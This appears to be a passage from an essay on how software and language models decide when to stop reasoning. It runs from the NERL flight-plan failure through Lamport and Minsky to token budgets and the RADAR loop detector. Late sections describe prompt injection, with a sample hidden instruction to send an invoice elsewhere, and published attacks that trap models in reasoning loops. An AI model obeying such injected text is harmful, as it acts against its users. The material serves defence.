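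NERL's engineers did not call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The engineers had to move the plan to a different queue, where messages stay until a person releases them. After that, the software processed new plans as usual, and NERL lifted the last restrictions by 18:03. No one reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but it probably cost airlines, passengers and others between £75 million and £100 million.

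The software detected an absurd result and refused to act on it, as people expect a sensible machine to do. But it had no way to reject one plan and continue with the next. The review panel concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan.

NERL defended the shutdown. The software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many, so skipping a plan might have been unsafe. The error had also prevented the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. Frequentis Comsoft added that messages have to stay in order, because a later message may amend an earlier one.

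These are reasonable concerns, but a designer could address them. The eventual solution showed that the message switch could set a plan aside without interpreting it. The switch could also hold back later messages about the same flight, and shut everything down only if several different plans failed within a short time. NERL could enter 60 plans per hour by hand across seven terminals, so one person could have entered the rejected plan in about seven minutes.

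Better testing might not have found the fault, since the software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of waypoints. NERL's design document required the software to handle duplicate codes, but the programmers left out the necessary logic. Designers can't foresee every such mistake, so a system needs a way to survive inputs no one anticipated.

### Can a system always decide in time?

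A time limit assumes that the system can decide promptly whether to stop. Lamport (2012), in *Buridan’s Principle*, argues that no physical device can always make a discrete choice, such as yes or no, within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity. The principle takes its name from the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport gives a mathematical version:

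1. A donkey that starts at the left bale stays there, and one that starts at the right bale stays there too.
2. The donkey's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started, so there are no sudden jumps as we vary the starting point.
3. If we move the starting point gradually from the left bale to the right, the donkey's position one day later must therefore pass through every point in between.
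4. So there are some starting points from which the donkey has reached neither bale after a day. The same is true for any other length of time, including one long enough to starve.

Lamport argues that having the donkey go left whenever it can't decide doesn't solve the problem, because the donkey then has to decide whether it can't decide. The shop's chain of checkers fails in much the same way. Random movements don't solve the problem either, since they can push the donkey toward the point of indecision as easily as away from it.

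Computer chips have this problem when a signal from another device arrives just as the chip checks for it. A wire may then carry a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some circuits treat as 0 and others as 1. Engineers can't rule this out completely, but they can give the circuit a little more time to settle, and the chance that the voltage is still in between falls exponentially with that time. If the chance halved every nanosecond, for example, it would be less than one in a thousand trillion after 50 nanoseconds.

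Suppose a program decides whether to keep thinking by scoring how promising its reasoning is, from 0 to 1, and stopping if the score is below 0.5. A score of 0.4999 causes no delay, because the computer has already stored both numbers as clear 0s and 1s and can compare them in a fixed time. Buridan's Principle therefore doesn't show that a computer could be unable to stop thinking. It does mean that a timer whose signal comes from outside the processor has a tiny chance of failing, so a time limit is almost certain to work but not guaranteed to.

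A similar problem arises if the designer replaces the comparison with more reasoning. A model that writes out arguments for and against another attempt may find them evenly balanced and keep weighing them. Lamport's human example is a driver at a railway crossing who switches between the brake and the accelerator as a train approaches. When the arguments are that close, an arbitrary choice loses little, while further thought may do serious harm.

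Lamport also describes a driver heading toward a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver slows down enough to stop before the tree, choosing between left and right may still take a long time, but the car won't crash. Similarly, an AI assistant that is unsure about a bank transfer can hold the money while it decides, so that indecision causes a delay instead of a wrong payment.

### Minsky's censors and the second brain

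Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that people learn to avoid fruitless reasoning. *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (Minsky, 1980) describes a child who hears "I am telling a lie" and goes back and forth between believing it and not. Minsky argues that no one can make everyday reasoning fully consistent, so people have to learn where it goes wrong. He mentions the legend of a mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox and answered that he would not take that step.

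Minsky proposed that minds contain "censors" that suppress unproductive thoughts. A simple censor stops a bad thought once it occurs. A more useful one detects the mental states that usually come before the bad thought, while alternatives are still available. But it depends on a memory of what preceded earlier failures, so it offers little protection the first time. Minsky guessed that people need few censors for formal logic, since they rarely discover a new paradox, but perhaps millions to avoid nonsense in general.

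He also imagined a mind with two parts. The A-brain deals with the outside world, while the B-brain observes only what happens inside the A-brain and can intervene there. The B-brain can notice that the A-brain is "meandering, circling, or confused" without knowing what the A-brain is thinking about.

This partly solves the ordering problem. The B-brain never reads the liar sentence, so the sentence can't confuse it directly. But the B-brain sees the sentence's effects on the A-brain, and an attacker might still be able to use those effects to mislead it.

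*B-Brains*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, gives an example of a false alarm in which the A-brain is adding up a long column of numbers and the B-brain may mistake this for a loop and interrupt. Minsky suggests that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on, which brings back the regress. He tested none of these ideas in either text. He also admitted that there is "no elegant answer" to how often a person may safely repeat the same kind of inference.

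### When is more thinking worth its cost?

A system can also decide when to stop by comparing the benefit of further thought with the time and effort it takes. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1952, Good distinguished reasoning that follows the rules of decision theory regardless of the time and effort required from what he called Type II rationality, which takes them into account.

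Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is how much the system expects it to improve the final decision, minus a penalty for the time and resources it uses. The system should continue while some computation has a positive value, then stop and act on its best current answer.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one nothing. A model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now, and each additional 1,000 tokens costs 1 cent.

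| Further reasoning | Expected chance of being right | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | Rises from 60% to 75% | 1.5 cents | 1 cent | Continue |
| Next 1,000 tokens | Rises from 75% to 80% | 0.5 cents | 1 cent | Stop |

The table counts only the gain from stopping right after the next computation. The full definition also counts what the system could gain by continuing well afterwards, but that is usually too hard to calculate. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes an approximation that also leaves out this later gain. This can make a system stop too early. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens only set up an equation and the next 1,000 solve it, raising the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points. Together, the two steps cost 2 cents and gain 3. But the first step alone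 gains nothing, so the system would never take it.

More work on a question with no answer gains nothing, so the rule would stop the system immediately if it estimated that gain correctly. But its estimate may be based on experience with solvable problems. Suppose an answer would be worth 10 cents, every 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent, and the system always expects the next 1,000 tokens to raise its chance of success by 15 percentage points. Those tokens then always seem to be worth 1.5 cents, so the system never stops. After 30,000 tokens, it has spent 30 cents, three times what an answer would have been worth.

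An attacker could cause the same mistake with a problem that always seems nearly solved. One protection is to limit the total tokens the model uses to the number a correct answer is worth, whatever the estimates are. In this example, the limit would stop the model after 10,000 tokens.

Estimating the gain also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that choosing the best sequence of computations is intractable. If a system already reasons well, choosing its computations perfectly may even make it perform worse overall, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution. A practical system therefore needs a rough estimate that takes little computation, and a fixed limit in case the estimate is wrong.

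### What engineers can do, and what it costs

For a language model, the simplest fixed limit is a token budget, which is easy to enforce but may cut off useful reasoning. Developers can also train the model to reason more briefly, or stop it when its confidence in an answer is high enough, though stopping too soon makes answers less accurate.

A watchdog is a timer that restarts a program unless the program regularly signals that it is working. It uses few resources, but a restart loses unfinished work. Restarting also doesn't help if the program then receives the same input again, as happened at NERL. Engineers can solve this by recording, outside the program, which input it is processing, and withholding any input that has already stopped it twice. A watchdog may also miss a model that is repeating itself, because the model is still producing text.

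Isolation limits the damage from a crash. If each request runs in a separate process with its own memory and time limits, a bad request crashes only its own process. This takes more memory and start-up time, and it is harder when requests depend on one another, as a flight plan and its amendments do.

A backup protects only against faults it doesn't share. NERL's two computers were in different rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, which helps if a cable breaks or a room floods. But they ran the same software. A backup written by a different team might have processed the plan correctly. NERL told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and safety-testing a second program. It does use different programs side by side for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. Different programs can still make the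 same mistake. For example, chatbots from more than one company wrongly claimed that there was a seahorse emoji.

A system can also use a third verdict, "needs review", and send doubtful inputs to a person. This is affordable only if such inputs are rare. NERL estimated that replacing 80% of its automatic processing with manual work would require about 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million per year. The designers have to decide whether to let an input through or block it while it waits for review.

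These measures do little against prompt injection, because a model can read a hidden instruction as quickly as any other sentence. Designers can instead separate untrusted text from instructions. In one such design, a model without access to any tools reads the web page, while a second model plans actions from the user's request and never sees the page. The first model is allowed to pass on only certain kinds of information, such as a price or a date. A hidden instruction on the page, such as "Send the invoice to this address", therefore never reaches the model that could carry it out.

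This separation makes an assistant less flexible. If a user asks it to complete the tasks listed in an email, the email has to influence what it does. The separation also doesn't stop the first model from reporting a false price or writing a summary that recommends the kettle. A simpler option is to label the web page as untrusted and give it to a single model, but this protects the user only if the model follows the label.

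### Detecting a loop before it starts

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested RADAR, a method that works somewhat like Minsky's B-brain. It monitors a model's attention as the model writes, without trying to understand the text. RADAR measures how the model divides its attention between the user's prompt and its own writing, and whether words that appear in both receive similar shares of attention in each. In one of the DeepSeek models, this similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

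A small classifier combines these measurements with the length of the text so far and sorts the reasoning into one of those four categories. It was right 89.8% of the time on average across five open models.

RADAR often raised an alert well before the model began to repeat itself. The table shows the average number of tokens the model had written at each point, for two published attacks and for the missing-premise questions from Fan and colleagues.

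| Input | RADAR 50% confident | RADAR 90% confident | Repetition begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 450 | 1,599 | 4,447 |
| Recur attack | 75 | 1,911 | 994 |
| LoopLLM attack | 997 | 2,461 | 2,141 |

If an operator waits until RADAR is 90% confident, the alarm will come too late for many attacks. Acting at 50% is faster but probably causes more false alarms. The table can't show how many, because it includes only cases where the model lost control of its reasoning.

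When RADAR detects trouble, it doesn't cut the response off. It shifts the model's attention toward the pattern seen in normal reasoning and lets the model continue. The researchers measured how often hostile inputs still caused loops, and how many ordinary questions the models answered correctly:

| Model | Loops, original | Loops, with RADAR | Correct, original | Correct, with RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
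| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.0% | 40.0% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40.8% | 24.8% | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.4% | 18.4% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.8% | 26.4% | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.8% | 26.4% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Average | 37.0% | 27.2% | 67.5% | 71.5% |

RADAR did not harm useful reasoning overall, and four of the five models answered more questions correctly with it. The differences for individual models may be less reliable than the averages. Every model's percentages are multiples of 0.8, which suggests about 125 tests per percentage. If so, the first model answered one fewer question correctly with RADAR, and the last model looped in three fewer responses.

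Zhang and colleagues tested RADAR on deliberate attacks because loops that arise by themselves were too rare to collect in large numbers. RADAR might also work on spontaneous loops, but they could not check this systematically. It needs access to a model's attention while the model is writing, so a company that uses another company's model over the internet usually can't add it. Even with RADAR, more than a quarter of the responses to hostile inputs ended in a loop, so the operator would still need a token budget to stop them.
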